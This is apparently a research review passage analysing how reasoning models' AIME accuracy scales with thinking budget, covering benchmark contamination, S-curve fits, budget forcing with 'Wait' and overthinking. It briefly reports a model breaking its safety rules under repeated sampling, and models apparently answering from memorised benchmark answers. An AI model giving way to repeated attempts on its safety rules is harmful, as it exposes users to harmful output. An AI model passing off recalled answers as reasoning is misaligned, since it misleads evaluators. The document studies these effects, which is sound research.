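AIME problems and answers circulate online soon after each exam, so training data collected later may include them. A high score might then reflect memorization more than reasoning. Several pieces of evidence suggest that this happens, but none shows how much it raises a model's curve.

*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* compared nine models on AIME 2025, which was new at the time, and on 933 problems from 1983 to 2024. All nine did worse on the new exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 72.8 to 58.7 percent, R1 from 73.9 to 56.0 and o1 from 80.2 to 73.3. The researchers suspected overfitting to the older problems. But those problems may also be easier on average, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the models had seen them in training.

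Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model without reasoning training, solved 40.4 percent of the old problems, while GPT-4o solved 18.8 percent. On the new exam, Llama solved 2.7 percent and GPT-4o solved 7.3 percent. Llama's fall behind GPT-4o is easier to explain if Llama had seen more of the old problems in training, because harder problems alone should have left it with some of its lead.

The gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because their knowledge ends in June 2024, after the 2024 AIME and before the 2025 one. Both models scored higher on the 2024 set at all three reasoning settings, by an average of 3.8 points. This is consistent with the models having seen the 2024 problems in training, but scores on two sets of 30 problems can easily differ by more than that by chance.

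Moon found a more direct sign of possible memorization in preliminary runs at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about ten output tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the problems at the same positions in the 2026 set, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. The model probably remembered the two 2025 answers, although Moon treats the comparison only as a check on whether the newer exam is fresh, not as proof.

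Exposure would change the shape of a curve as well as its height. A remembered answer needs no thinking, so it helps most at small budgets, where the model would otherwise fail. At large budgets the model might have solved the same problem anyway. If a model remembers two answers that it could otherwise reach only with long thinking, its score rises by up to 6.7 points at the smallest budget and stays the same at the largest. Over four doublings, that lowers the slope by up to 1.7 points per doubling, which makes longer thinking look less useful.

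Contamination is a particular problem for the pooled analysis, which uses AIME 2025 for models released both before and after the exam. Later models are more likely to have been trained on the problems, which could raise and flatten their curves. Both changes appear in Ruiloba Portilla's results, and his data can't separate the effect of exposure from real improvement.

Prior exposure to the problems is much less likely to account for the rise within a single model's curve. The gpt-oss models gained 42 and 55 points between low and high effort on an exam held after their knowledge cutoff. The AIME 2026 curves are probably fairly clean for the models Moon tested, since the exam took place in February 2026, after their documented cutoffs, though only about a month after those of Anthropic's models. The version of DeepSeek V4 Flash in the table is labelled 0731, which appears to be a date more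 than five months after the exam. There is no evidence that this model had seen the problems, but exposure would also produce a curve like its own, which starts at 96.3 percent at low effort and stays flat.

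## Why does accuracy rise with the logarithm of thinking time, and why does it level off?

The simplest explanation depends more on how the problems vary than on how the language model reasons. Suppose each problem needs a certain number of thinking tokens, and the language model solves it if its budget is at least that large and fails otherwise. Suppose also that these numbers vary so widely that a logarithmic scale suits them best. Accuracy at budget T is then the share of problems that need T tokens or fewer. This theoretical model, called the spread model here, is a deliberate simplification, and nobody has directly measured how many tokens AIME problems need.

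If the logarithms of the needs follow a bell curve, the formula is

A(T) = Φ((log2 T − log2 M) / s),

where M is the median need, s is the spread (the standard deviation of the needs, counted in doublings) and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Take a median need of 4,096 tokens and a spread of two doublings, so that about two thirds of the problems need between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. The table shows the resulting scores in percent, next to three variations.

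| Budget in tokens | Spread model | Straight line fitted to the five smallest budgets | One problem in five never solved | Harder set, median need 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 2.3 |
| 2,048 | 30.9 | 32.5 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| 4,096 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 15.9 |
| 8,192 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 55.3 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 67.3 | 50.0 |
| 32,768 | 93.3 | 102.4 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
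| 65,536 | 97.7 | 119.9 | 78.2 | 84.1 |

Each time the thinking budget doubles, the model can also solve the problems that need more than the old budget but no more than the new one. Near the median required budget, each doubling adds a similar number of problems, so the score rises by 15, 19, 19 and 15 points over the first four doublings. Few problems remain after that, so the next two doublings add only 9 and 4 points.

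The middle of the S-curve looks straight. A log-linear fit to the five smallest budgets rises 17.5 points per doubling and is within 1.7 points of each score, or half a problem on an AIME set. But the line passes 100 percent at about 30,000 tokens, less than double the largest budget in the fit.

### Why the needs might spread this way

The factors that make a problem hard tend to multiply the thinking time it needs. A problem with twice as many steps and three times as many dead ends per step may take six times as long. If the time needed is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. This argument makes a bell curve plausible but is not evidence for one.

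Moon's costs for Claude Sonnet 5 on AIME 2026 allow a rough check of the example's spread of two doublings. The mean cost is about twice the median, which implies a spread of 1.6 doublings if the costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under the same assumption, the most expensive twentieth of the attempts implies 1.8. Two doublings is therefore realistic, although cost reflects how much the model wrote, including any checking after it had found the answer.

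The spread model matches the rise that Ord read off OpenAI's o1 chart only if the spread is wider, at almost four doublings. But that chart is for a different model and different exams.

### Easy and hard problem sets

If every problem needs four times as many tokens, the curve keeps its shape and moves two doublings to the right, as in the last column of the table. The straight stretch then runs from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens instead of from 1,024 to 16,384. A researcher who tests budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens might therefore see a flat line on an easy problem set, a straight rise on a harder one and only the start of a rise on the hardest.

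Results on problem sets of different difficulty fit this explanation. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looked for the smallest token budget at which a reasoning model reached, and then kept, 95 percent of its accuracy without a limit. On GSM8K and MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH set), this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. On the AIME, no budget qualified, because some chains never reached an answer and accuracy did not settle. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) used 14 elementary tasks, such as adding or sorting lists of numbers, and found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models gained nothing between low and high effort. Such tasks probably need less reasoning than even the shortest chains these models write.

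How much thinking a problem needs depends on the model as well as the problem. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) proposed an early version of this idea, in which each problem has a minimum number of tokens for a given model. By its estimate, the average minimum was 42.4 tokens for Claude Haiku and 17.9 for Claude Sonnet, though the two had similar accuracy on the benchmark. A better model can therefore move the curve to the left, as an easier exam would, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol starts so close to its best score.

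### A test on small models

The best direct evidence for an S-shaped curve comes from *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), which studies how many copies of a model should debate a problem when they share a fixed number of tokens. To answer that question, the researchers tested single copies of five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on four sets of 500 questions, including MATH-500, with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was near zero at the smallest caps, rose sharply and then levelled off.

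Their formula is A(T) = c·T^κ / (T^κ + M^κ), where c is the ceiling, M the midpoint and κ the steepness. On a logarithmic axis it looks almost the same as the bell-curve version, with a spread of about 2.6/κ doublings. They interpret the fraction as the probability that a solution fits within T tokens, which makes M the median length of a solution. When they checked this on two models, the fitted midpoint was within 4 percent of the median length of a finished answer on GSM8K and within 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

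The agreement comes partly from the scoring. A chain that hits the cap before it states an answer usually scores nothing, so the curve largely measures how many chains finish. A reasoning model that has to answer when its budget runs out might still get some of those problems right. The five models were also ordinary instruction-following models. On MATH-500, their midpoints were between 222 and 475 tokens, and their κ values, from 2.4 to 3.7, correspond to spreads of only 0.7 to 1.1 doublings, so their curves rise much more steeply than the curve in the AIME example.

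Two smaller results are consistent with this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to think for 256 tokens on GSM8K problems, and the model used 433. When prompted for 1,024, it used 735, so the length seems to depend more on the problem than on the request. *DART* (2025) varied the length of the reasoning chains directly and found that accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve, which it illustrates with only ten MATH-500 problems.

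The S-shaped curve in *DART* also shows that the spread model is too simple, because a real problem has no exact threshold. One attempt may find the key idea after 2,000 tokens and another after 8,000, and this variation adds to the differences between problems. If the typical thinking time needed has a spread of 1.7 doublings across the exam, and repeated attempts at one problem have a spread of 1, the combined spread is about 2, and an average curve shows only that combined spread.

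### Ceilings

So far the curve has approached 100 percent. To give it a lower ceiling, assume that the language model never solves a share u of the problems, however long it thinks. The formula becomes

A(T) = (1 − u)·Φ((log2 T − log2 M) / s),

and 1 − u is the ceiling. With u at one fifth, or 6 of 30 AIME problems, every score in the table shrinks by a fifth, and so does the slope. A straight line fitted to the five smallest budgets now predicts 82 percent at 32,768 tokens and 96 percent at 65,536. Both are possible scores, so nothing alerts the reader that the line is wrong, but the true values are 75 and 78.

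A ceiling on accuracy is hard to detect from measurements at short thinking budgets. Suppose a researcher measures this curve at four budgets up to 8,192 tokens, where it reaches 55 percent. A second curve, with no ceiling below 100 percent, a median need of about 6,400 tokens and a spread of 2.35 doublings, stays within one point of it at all four budgets. At 65,536 tokens, the first curve reaches 78 percent and the second 92 percent. One or two measurements at much longer budgets would therefore help distinguish the curves, while extra measurements between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens would barely help.

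The fits by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model's accuracy ceiling and the number of tokens it needs vary separately. On MATH-500, Falcon3-7B and Gemma-3-12B had nearly the same midpoint, 475 and 459 tokens, but ceilings of 61 and 75 percent. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B to write shorter chains. Accuracy barely changed on questions the model had mostly failed before, while it was sensitive to length on questions the model solved some of the time. This fits the idea that length doesn't matter for some problems, but the training only shortened the chains, and longer ones might still have helped.

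Some apparent ceilings on accuracy come from the range of thinking budgets tested. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) labels 31.8 percent of GSM8K problems "impossible" because the model failed them at every thinking budget up to 512 tokens. Yet the paper reports that Qwen3-8B solved 87 percent of the set with thinking switched off and a limit of 256 tokens. The model could probably solve most of the "impossible" problems, but its chains of thought were too long for the limit.

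Models can also level off at the same accuracy for different reasons. A model may never solve certain problems, or it may have a small chance of a slip on every problem, which more thinking might not remove. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which have equal top scores on AIME 2026, may be an example. Only results for each problem, with repeated attempts, can distinguish these causes.

### Other formulas

Srivastava and colleagues described accuracy on their elementary tasks with a saturating exponential,

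A(T) = A_max·(1 − e^(−T/τ)),

plus a term for errors. The exponential part follows if every extra token has the same chance of completing the solution, on every problem. Their τ was about 1,000 tokens, so without the error term the curve reaches 63 percent of its ceiling at 1,000 tokens, 86 percent at 2,000 and 95 percent at 3,000.

This curve is also S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. It corresponds to token needs with a spread of 1.85 doublings and relatively few very hard problems. With a median need of 4,096 tokens and a ceiling of 100 percent, it gives accuracies of 16, 29, 50, 75, 94 and over 99 percent at the first six budgets in the table. It stays within two points of the spread model up to the median, but is ten points higher at 16,384 tokens.

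The assumption that all problems are equally likely to be solved is doubtful. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when the chance of success varies between problems and a model gets repeated attempts at each, with one success being enough. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.5, the chance of failure is 50 percent after one attempt, 12.5 percent after three and 0.8 percent after seven. But if p varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which is 50, 25 and 12.5 percent after the same numbers of attempts. Most of the remaining failures come from problems with a tiny p, and the average failure rate falls as a power law, by roughly the same factor each time the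 number of attempts doubles.

They proved that, for many attempts, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the share of problems with a success probability of p per attempt behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. Consistent with this, the Pythia models' failure rate on 128 MATH problems fell exponentially with more attempts on each problem, but as a power law on average. In a separate experiment on getting models to break their safety rules, Llama 3 8B did so on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of very hard prompts, and the power law did not appear.

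The theorem does not carry over directly to thinking time, because attempts are independent of one another and the tokens in a chain are not. Still, it shows how a smooth average curve can look quite different from the curves for single problems. The same arithmetic also produces a log-linear curve if p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.001 and 1. After the first few attempts, each doubling of their number then adds about ten percentage points to accuracy, until there are nearly 1,000. This is the spread model with attempts in place of tokens, and it may be why Greenblatt's brute-force sampling with GPT-4o gave a log-linear rise.

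A theory with a different shape comes from Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, who treat a chain of thought as a series of choices that leads to one of N possible answers. With more steps, each choice is between fewer options and so is easier, but there are more chances to go wrong. The error in their theory is proportional to

n·N^(2/(nd)),

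where n is the number of steps and d measures how many dimensions the model's internal representation of the text uses. The error is lowest at n = (2/d)·ln N and rises on either side.

Error rises slowly at first as a chain grows past its best length. By the formula, error is 21 percent above the minimum at twice the best length and 89 percent above it at four times. A chain of half the best length has 36 percent more error than the minimum. A model that fails on 10 percent of problems at its best length would fail on 12 percent at twice that length and 19 percent at four times.

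We can't yet use the theory to set a thinking budget. With the 1,000 possible AIME answers and d = 2, a value used in one of the paper's illustrations, the best chain has about seven steps, whereas real chains run to thousands of tokens. The experiments on language models are also limited. Nadgir and colleagues used five prompts to get chains of five lengths from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH-500, and from DeepSeek-V3 on the AIME exams of 2022 to 2024. Error was lowest at an intermediate length in most cases, but they chose the boundaries between their groups of AIME problems to give the clearest signal, and the hardest group had no clear best length. They say the results do not definitively prove that a best length exists.

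### Telling the formulas apart

The formulas differ most in how the percentage of unsolved problems falls after the model has solved half of them. The table shows this percentage. The power law here is (1 + T/g)^(−1/2), with g chosen so that half the problems remain unsolved at 4,096 tokens.

| Formula | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating exponential | 50 | 25 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
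| Spread model | 50 | 31 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Power law | 50 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| Spread model, one in five never solved | 60 | 45 | 33 | 25 | 22 |

Under the tree theory, failures would eventually increase again. The power law and the ceiling are the hardest to tell apart because both leave persistent failures, and the difference shows only over several more doublings of thinking time.

Nguyen and colleagues compared five formulas by leaving out one token cap at a time and predicting its accuracy from the rest. Their S-curve had a typical error of 3.6 points, compared with 11.7 for a power law in tokens. The power law rises fastest at the very start, whereas measured accuracy stayed near zero until the cap was large enough to fit a solution. They also fitted each formula to caps up to 2,048 tokens and predicted the score at 4,096, where the S-curve's error was 0.4 points. This was an easy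 test of extrapolation because the curves had already levelled off, and a step function that cannot predict further gains also did well.

Even with seven caps and 500 questions, a fitted S-curve can be unreliable. One curve, fitted to Gemma-3-12B on a multiple-choice test of common sense, had an error of 0.7 points on the caps used to fit it and 12.4 on caps left out, a sign of overfitting. The AIME 2026 curves have only three to five points each, and a formula with a ceiling, a midpoint and a steepness can pass through almost any three rising scores. At 97.7 percent on AIME, a model misses less than one problem in 30, which is too few to measure how fast the remaining errors shrink.

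Several curves can fit the same scores closely yet predict different accuracies at larger token budgets. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a model's accuracy on MMMU, a test that requires reasoning about both images and text. The model scored 61.6, 67.7, 72.3, 75.2 and 76.0 percent with budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. A saturating exponential fits poorly, missing the second score by about 3.5 points. An S-curve with a ceiling of 77.5 percent comes within half a point of all five scores, a power law for the error rate within 1.5 points, and a straight log-linear line within two. At 128,000 tokens, these three curves predict 77, 84 and 89 percent respectively. The small gain from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens favours the S-curve, but 16,000 was a maximum allowance and the model may not have used it all.

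## What happens when a model is forced to stop early or keep thinking?

When a model fails a problem, its score doesn't show whether a longer chain of thought would have helped. Budget forcing tests this by changing where the chain ends. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the method in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1 chart, and described their result as the first reproduction of OpenAI's curves.

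s1-32B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model without reasoning training. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes and used 1,000 questions paired with chains of thought from one of Google's reasoning models. Budget forcing works by controlling the marker that ends the model's thinking.

To shorten a reasoning chain, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker at a set limit, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:", which forces the model to answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* does this by setting the score of every other token to minus infinity, so the marker is the only possible next token.

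To lengthen a chain, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait" when the model is about to produce it, and the model continues from there. In one of the s1 paper's examples, the model counts the letters r in "raspberry", gets two and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it re-reads the question, counts again and gets three. The software can repeat this until the chain fills the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once.

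### Two more problems out of 30

Forcing s1-32B to keep thinking, by blocking its end-of-thinking marker and adding "Wait", raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15 problems to 17 (50.0 to 56.7 percent). It solved 16 with two "Wait"s, and its best score took an average of about 7,320 thinking tokens per problem. The score had leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could make the model repeat itself in loops.

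Adding "Wait" raised the AIME score from 15 to 16 problems, while adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" left it at 15. Blocking the marker twice without adding a word also left it at 15 and lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.0 to 90.2 percent.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) cites the rise from 50 to 57 percent as evidence that a model may present an answer before it finishes reasoning. The raspberry example shows that this can happen, but a net gain of two AIME problems is weak evidence that it happens often. Even if the forced run solved all 15 problems that the original run solved and two more, the runs would differ on only two problems, and both would favour the forced run one time in four if forcing made no difference. The score of 17 is also the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate the method's benefit.

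Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined s1's published outputs problem by problem. Most answers stayed the same no matter how many times the software added "Wait". The early changes came from two problems. After one "Wait", s1 solved only the first of these, and after two, it solved only the second. The score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, so a user would need to know the right answer to decide when to stop.

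Wu also ran four other models on the same exam several times, adding one and then two "Wait"s. The table gives their accuracy in percent, and its last column shows how often the first "Wait" left the answer unchanged.

| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Same answer after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
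| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

The strongest model, which was trained on R1's chains of thought, gained no accuracy and almost never changed its answer. After the second "Wait", more than half of its responses repeated the previous one word for word.

### Asking for a length instead

A simpler way to control thinking time is to state a length in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues compared this with budget forcing on three measures:

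- Control is the share of test runs in which the model's token use stays within limits set beforehand.
- Scaling is the average slope of the curve. For every pair of runs, it divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in thinking tokens, and then averages the results.
- Performance is the best accuracy in any run.

They tried three kinds of instruction: a maximum number of tokens, a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, and a general request to think for a short or a long time. They also combined the first two with forcing.

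| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7 | 5 |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0 | 5 |
| Token limit plus forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0 | 5 |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7 | 5 |
| Step limit plus forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7 | 5 |
| "Short" or "long" request | 50% | 25 | 36.7 | 2 |

Token limits failed because the model could not count its tokens reliably, even after training to do so. Step limits barely changed the total length, because the model wrote longer steps when the limit was low and shorter ones when it was high. The general request did lengthen the thinking.

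Forcing has perfect control because the software enforces the limit. Its performance advantage is less certain, because 56.7 and 40.0 percent are only five problems apart. The scaling column is the hardest to interpret. Its highest value, 25, is for the vague request to think for a short or long time, but that value is a single slope calculated from two runs.

The scaling measure also depends on the range of budgets tested. On a log-linear curve that gains 6 points per doubling, the slope is 6 points per thousand tokens between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, but less than 0.4 between 16,000 and 32,000. Two methods with the same points per doubling can therefore get very different scaling scores if one produces longer chains.

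When the prompt allowed up to 512 steps, accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because the model's response overflowed the context window on 12 of the 30 questions. At 100 tokens each, 512 steps come to about 51,000 tokens, while Wu gives 32,768 as the most that s1 supports. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether longer reasoning makes answers worse.

### Why continuing adds so little

Perhaps "Wait" is the wrong prompt. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, looked for a better one by adding a new token to the model's vocabulary. They trained only the list of numbers that represents this token, using RL that rewarded correct answers in the requested format. The token started as a copy of "Wait", and training took about five days for each model.

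Researchers took small models distilled from R1, meaning that the models had learned from R1's chains of thought, and tested a learned token that forces them to keep thinking. With a limit of 8,192 thinking tokens and one forced continuation, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 44.9 to 46.2 percent. Each score averages 64 attempts per problem and has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference. On AIME 2025, accuracy went from 35.8 to 35.9 percent. Raising the limit to 9,216 tokens without forcing a continuation brought the 2024 score to 46.1 percent, nearly the same as with the learned token.

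An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception. Its accuracy rose from 35.7 to 41.6 percent on AIME 2024, but by less than one percentage point on AIME 2025. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its accuracy rose from 78 to 93 percent, so it had probably been stopping too soon or making careless mistakes that a second look could fix.

Some of the gains on easier tests came from formatting. When Ringel and colleagues accepted only answers in the requested format, the learned token, with up to three continuations, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 15 points. The gain fell to under six points when a second language model also checked the answers that didn't follow the format.

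Forcing a model to continue can help only if it tries to stop before it reaches the token limit. Ringel and colleagues noted that their models already wrote long chains on the AIME, which may be why the learned token added little there. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* reports that its model, run without a limit, finished thinking on only 113 of 200 older AIME problems. It answered 96.5 percent of those correctly, so a "Wait" could fix only about four wrong answers, or two percentage points on the whole set. Most of the failures were on the other 87 problems, where the chain did not converge and there was no end-of-thinking marker to block.

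*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* tested what happens when models are forced to keep thinking, using 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The researchers removed the final answer from each chain of thought, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave the higher probability, and let the model continue. They repeated this 40 times. The chains of QwQ and the R1-distilled models grew to nearly three times their original length. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and for the smallest distilled R1 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For LIMO and the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated, with no further gain after about ten repetitions.

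The models rarely changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the rate of such changes always stayed below 10 percent. The two larger distilled models kept their wrong answer in at least 70 percent of cases. QwQ kept its wrong answer in only 32 percent, but it mostly switched to other wrong answers, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

The balance between repairing and spoiling also depends on how good the model is to begin with. If A is the accuracy before the continuation, r the chance that it repairs a wrong answer and w the chance that it spoils a right one, accuracy changes by

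(1 − A)·r − A·w.

Suppose further thinking corrects 10 percent of a model's wrong answers (r) and spoils 5 percent of its right ones (w). A model that starts at 50 percent accuracy gains 2.5 points, one at 67 percent stays about the same, and one at 80 percent loses two points because it has more right answers to spoil. The more accurate a model already is, the lower w must be relative to r for further thinking to help.

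The study also compared continuing one chain with starting again. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the model's answers is right. For the same number of tokens, ten independent attempts improved coverage much more than 40 revisions did, both for QwQ and for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which answer is right, so it overstates what a contestant would score. Because of the cost, the researchers did not force the full R1 model to continue, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

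Having a model continue from a summary of its reasoning may work better than prompting it to keep thinking. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) forced Qwen3-4B-Instruct to continue with "Wait, let me continue thinking". Its score improved modestly, to 56.7 percent on AIME 2025, and its answers rarely changed after the first few rounds. A version trained to reason in short stretches, carrying a summary from one to the next, reached 74.9 percent. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the summaries.

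### Cutting and stretching answer different questions

Researchers often draw the shortened and lengthened chains as one curve. In the s1 chart, Muennighoff and colleagues got two of the points by cutting chains at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and the three rightmost by adding "Wait" two, four and six times. The curve therefore combines the effect of stopping a model early with the effect of making it continue, even though the horizontal axis is the same throughout.

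Cutting a chain short measures how soon it contains enough to produce the right answer. The limit changes only the ending, so cutting can't raise accuracy much above the model's score without a limit. The small possible gain comes from the few chains that would otherwise have looped forever and now end with a guess.

Accuracy rose with the token limit in every model on which Wu could enforce one, including two that nobody had trained on long chains of thought. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved few problems at any length. Accuracy rises with the limit because different problems need solutions of different lengths, as in the spread model. Wu concluded that most of s1's rise came from the limits, not from the added "Wait"s. Models with short chains began to lose correct answers when the limit was only about 100 tokens below what they needed. s1 could still solve some problems with a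 third of its chain, probably because it often reached the answer early and spent the rest checking it.

One recent method measures accuracy at different thinking budgets on the same chains. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) lets a model write up to 128,000 tokens, pauses it every 8,192 tokens and forces an answer from a copy, while the original continues unaffected. A single run gives scores at 16 budgets, and the differences between them cannot come from random variation between separately sampled chains.

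The forced answer matters most at small budgets. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. None of its AIME chains had finished by then, and it scored close to zero without a forced answer. Forcing an answer added 8.9 points on the AIME and 56.2 points on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Some of the GPQA gain must have come from blind guessing, which hardly helps on the AIME.

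Stretching tests whether the model can improve on an answer after it would normally have stopped. The model may never have learned to do anything useful with the text it is forced to add. If accuracy stays flat after several "Wait"s, this kind of continuation has stopped helping, but a chain planned from the start to be twice as long might still help.

### What training does that forcing cannot

A model trained to think for longer might use the time differently, by exploring more approaches before choosing one or checking each step as it goes. Wu points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through RL to write longer chains of thought as its accuracy rose. But that model was also getting better at mathematics during training, so its progress doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

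Zavidnyi and colleagues ran a more controlled test in the opposite direction, using RL on competition mathematics to train models to work within a limit. They stopped each practice attempt at a fixed number of tokens. A correct answer earned a reward, and an attempt that hit the limit without an answer earned nothing. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with 16 attempts at each and no forced answers.

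| Token limit during the test | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Trained on competition problems, 8k limit | 1.1 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Trained on GSM8K, 8k limit | 0.0 | 2.8 | 20.7 | 52.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |

Training on competition problems raised accuracy by 41 points with an 8,000-token limit but lowered it by 22 points with a 64,000-token limit, because the model had learned to be brief and no longer used the extra tokens. Across repeated training runs, its average output with the 64,000-token limit was about 6,200 tokens, compared with 27,300 before training. Training on the much easier GSM8K problems, where responses seldom hit the limit, hurt accuracy less.

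They also trained a version with a limit of 4,000 tokens and tried budget forcing in both directions. At 4,000 tokens, the trained version beat the original by 34.8 points, while cutting the original short and demanding an answer raised its score by only 8.9 points. A curve made by cutting the original short would therefore greatly understate what a model of the same size can do with 4,000 tokens when trained for that limit.

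Forcing the trained model to keep thinking didn't recover the accuracy it had lost at long budgets. With up to four "Wait"s and a 64,000-token limit, its AIME score changed by 0.0 points and stayed about 30 points below the original model's. Zavidnyi and colleagues take this as a sign that training compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop early. But the test was limited, because the continuations added only about 2,600 tokens on average and left the chains far shorter than the original model's. The model might do better if it wrote 27,000 tokens, but adding "Wait" did not make it write that much.

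The effect seems to come from penalising unfinished work. When Zavidnyi and colleagues let cut-off practice attempts finish with a forced answer, most of the loss at long budgets disappeared, but so did most of the gain at short ones. When they trained on example solutions without RL, artificially shortened examples produced the same flattening, but naturally short ones did not.

*SkillFactory* (2025) also found little benefit from forcing a model trained only with RL to keep thinking, this time on puzzles. When the model, trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens, continued to 8,192, it gained 1.2 points on one puzzle task and lost 2.3 on another. A model distilled from R1 gained 4.7 and 1.9 points on the same tasks.

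Muennighoff and colleagues had left open whether budget forcing would work better on a model trained with RL. These experiments suggest that it does not for small models trained under tight length limits, but they don't settle the question for large models that could write long chains during training. They also suggest another possible cause of a plateau on a commercial model's curve. If the developer cut off training attempts at a certain length, the curve may flatten near that length, even though the same model trained with a higher limit could have kept improving.

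## Does accuracy fall when a model thinks too long?

A model that has reached the right answer can change it to a wrong one if it keeps thinking, which researchers call overthinking. Several teams have published accuracy curves that rise with the thinking budget, peak and then fall, and they have usually attributed the fall to overthinking. But a curve can also fall without any answer getting worse, because the average covers a different mix of reasoning chains at long budgets than at short ones.

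### Falls under repeated forcing

The largest fall comes from Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?* They gave the 1,320 test questions of GSM8K to the smallest model distilled from R1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the model stopped by itself, it used an average of 385 thinking tokens and scored 82.2 percent. They then kept it from ending its thinking and repeatedly added "Wait". Accuracy rose to 87.3 percent at 1,100 tokens and then fell steadily, reaching 70.3 percent at 15,980.

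On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy rose from 83.2 percent at 2,657 tokens to 84.7 percent at 4,983, then fell to 78.3 percent at 16,109. Accuracy also rose and then fell for two larger distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and for all three models on AIME 2024. The 17-point fall on GSM8K amounts to about 224 questions, far more than chance would produce. A changing mix of problems can't explain it either, because the average includes every question at every length.

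Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is an illusion. In their theoretical model, the answers lie on a number line and follow a bell curve with variance σ_π². The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with variance σ_r², and the two centres are a distance d apart. The expected reward is

exp(−d²/(2S)) / √(2πS), where S = σ_π² + σ_r².

The expected reward is highest when S = d². With d = 3 and σ_r = 1, it is 0.004 if the answers never vary, 0.081 if their variance is 8, and 0.038 if their variance is 100. As the answers spread out, the expected reward rises and then falls, although their centre never moves closer to the target. On this view, each "Wait" makes the model's answers more random, and at first some of them are right by luck.

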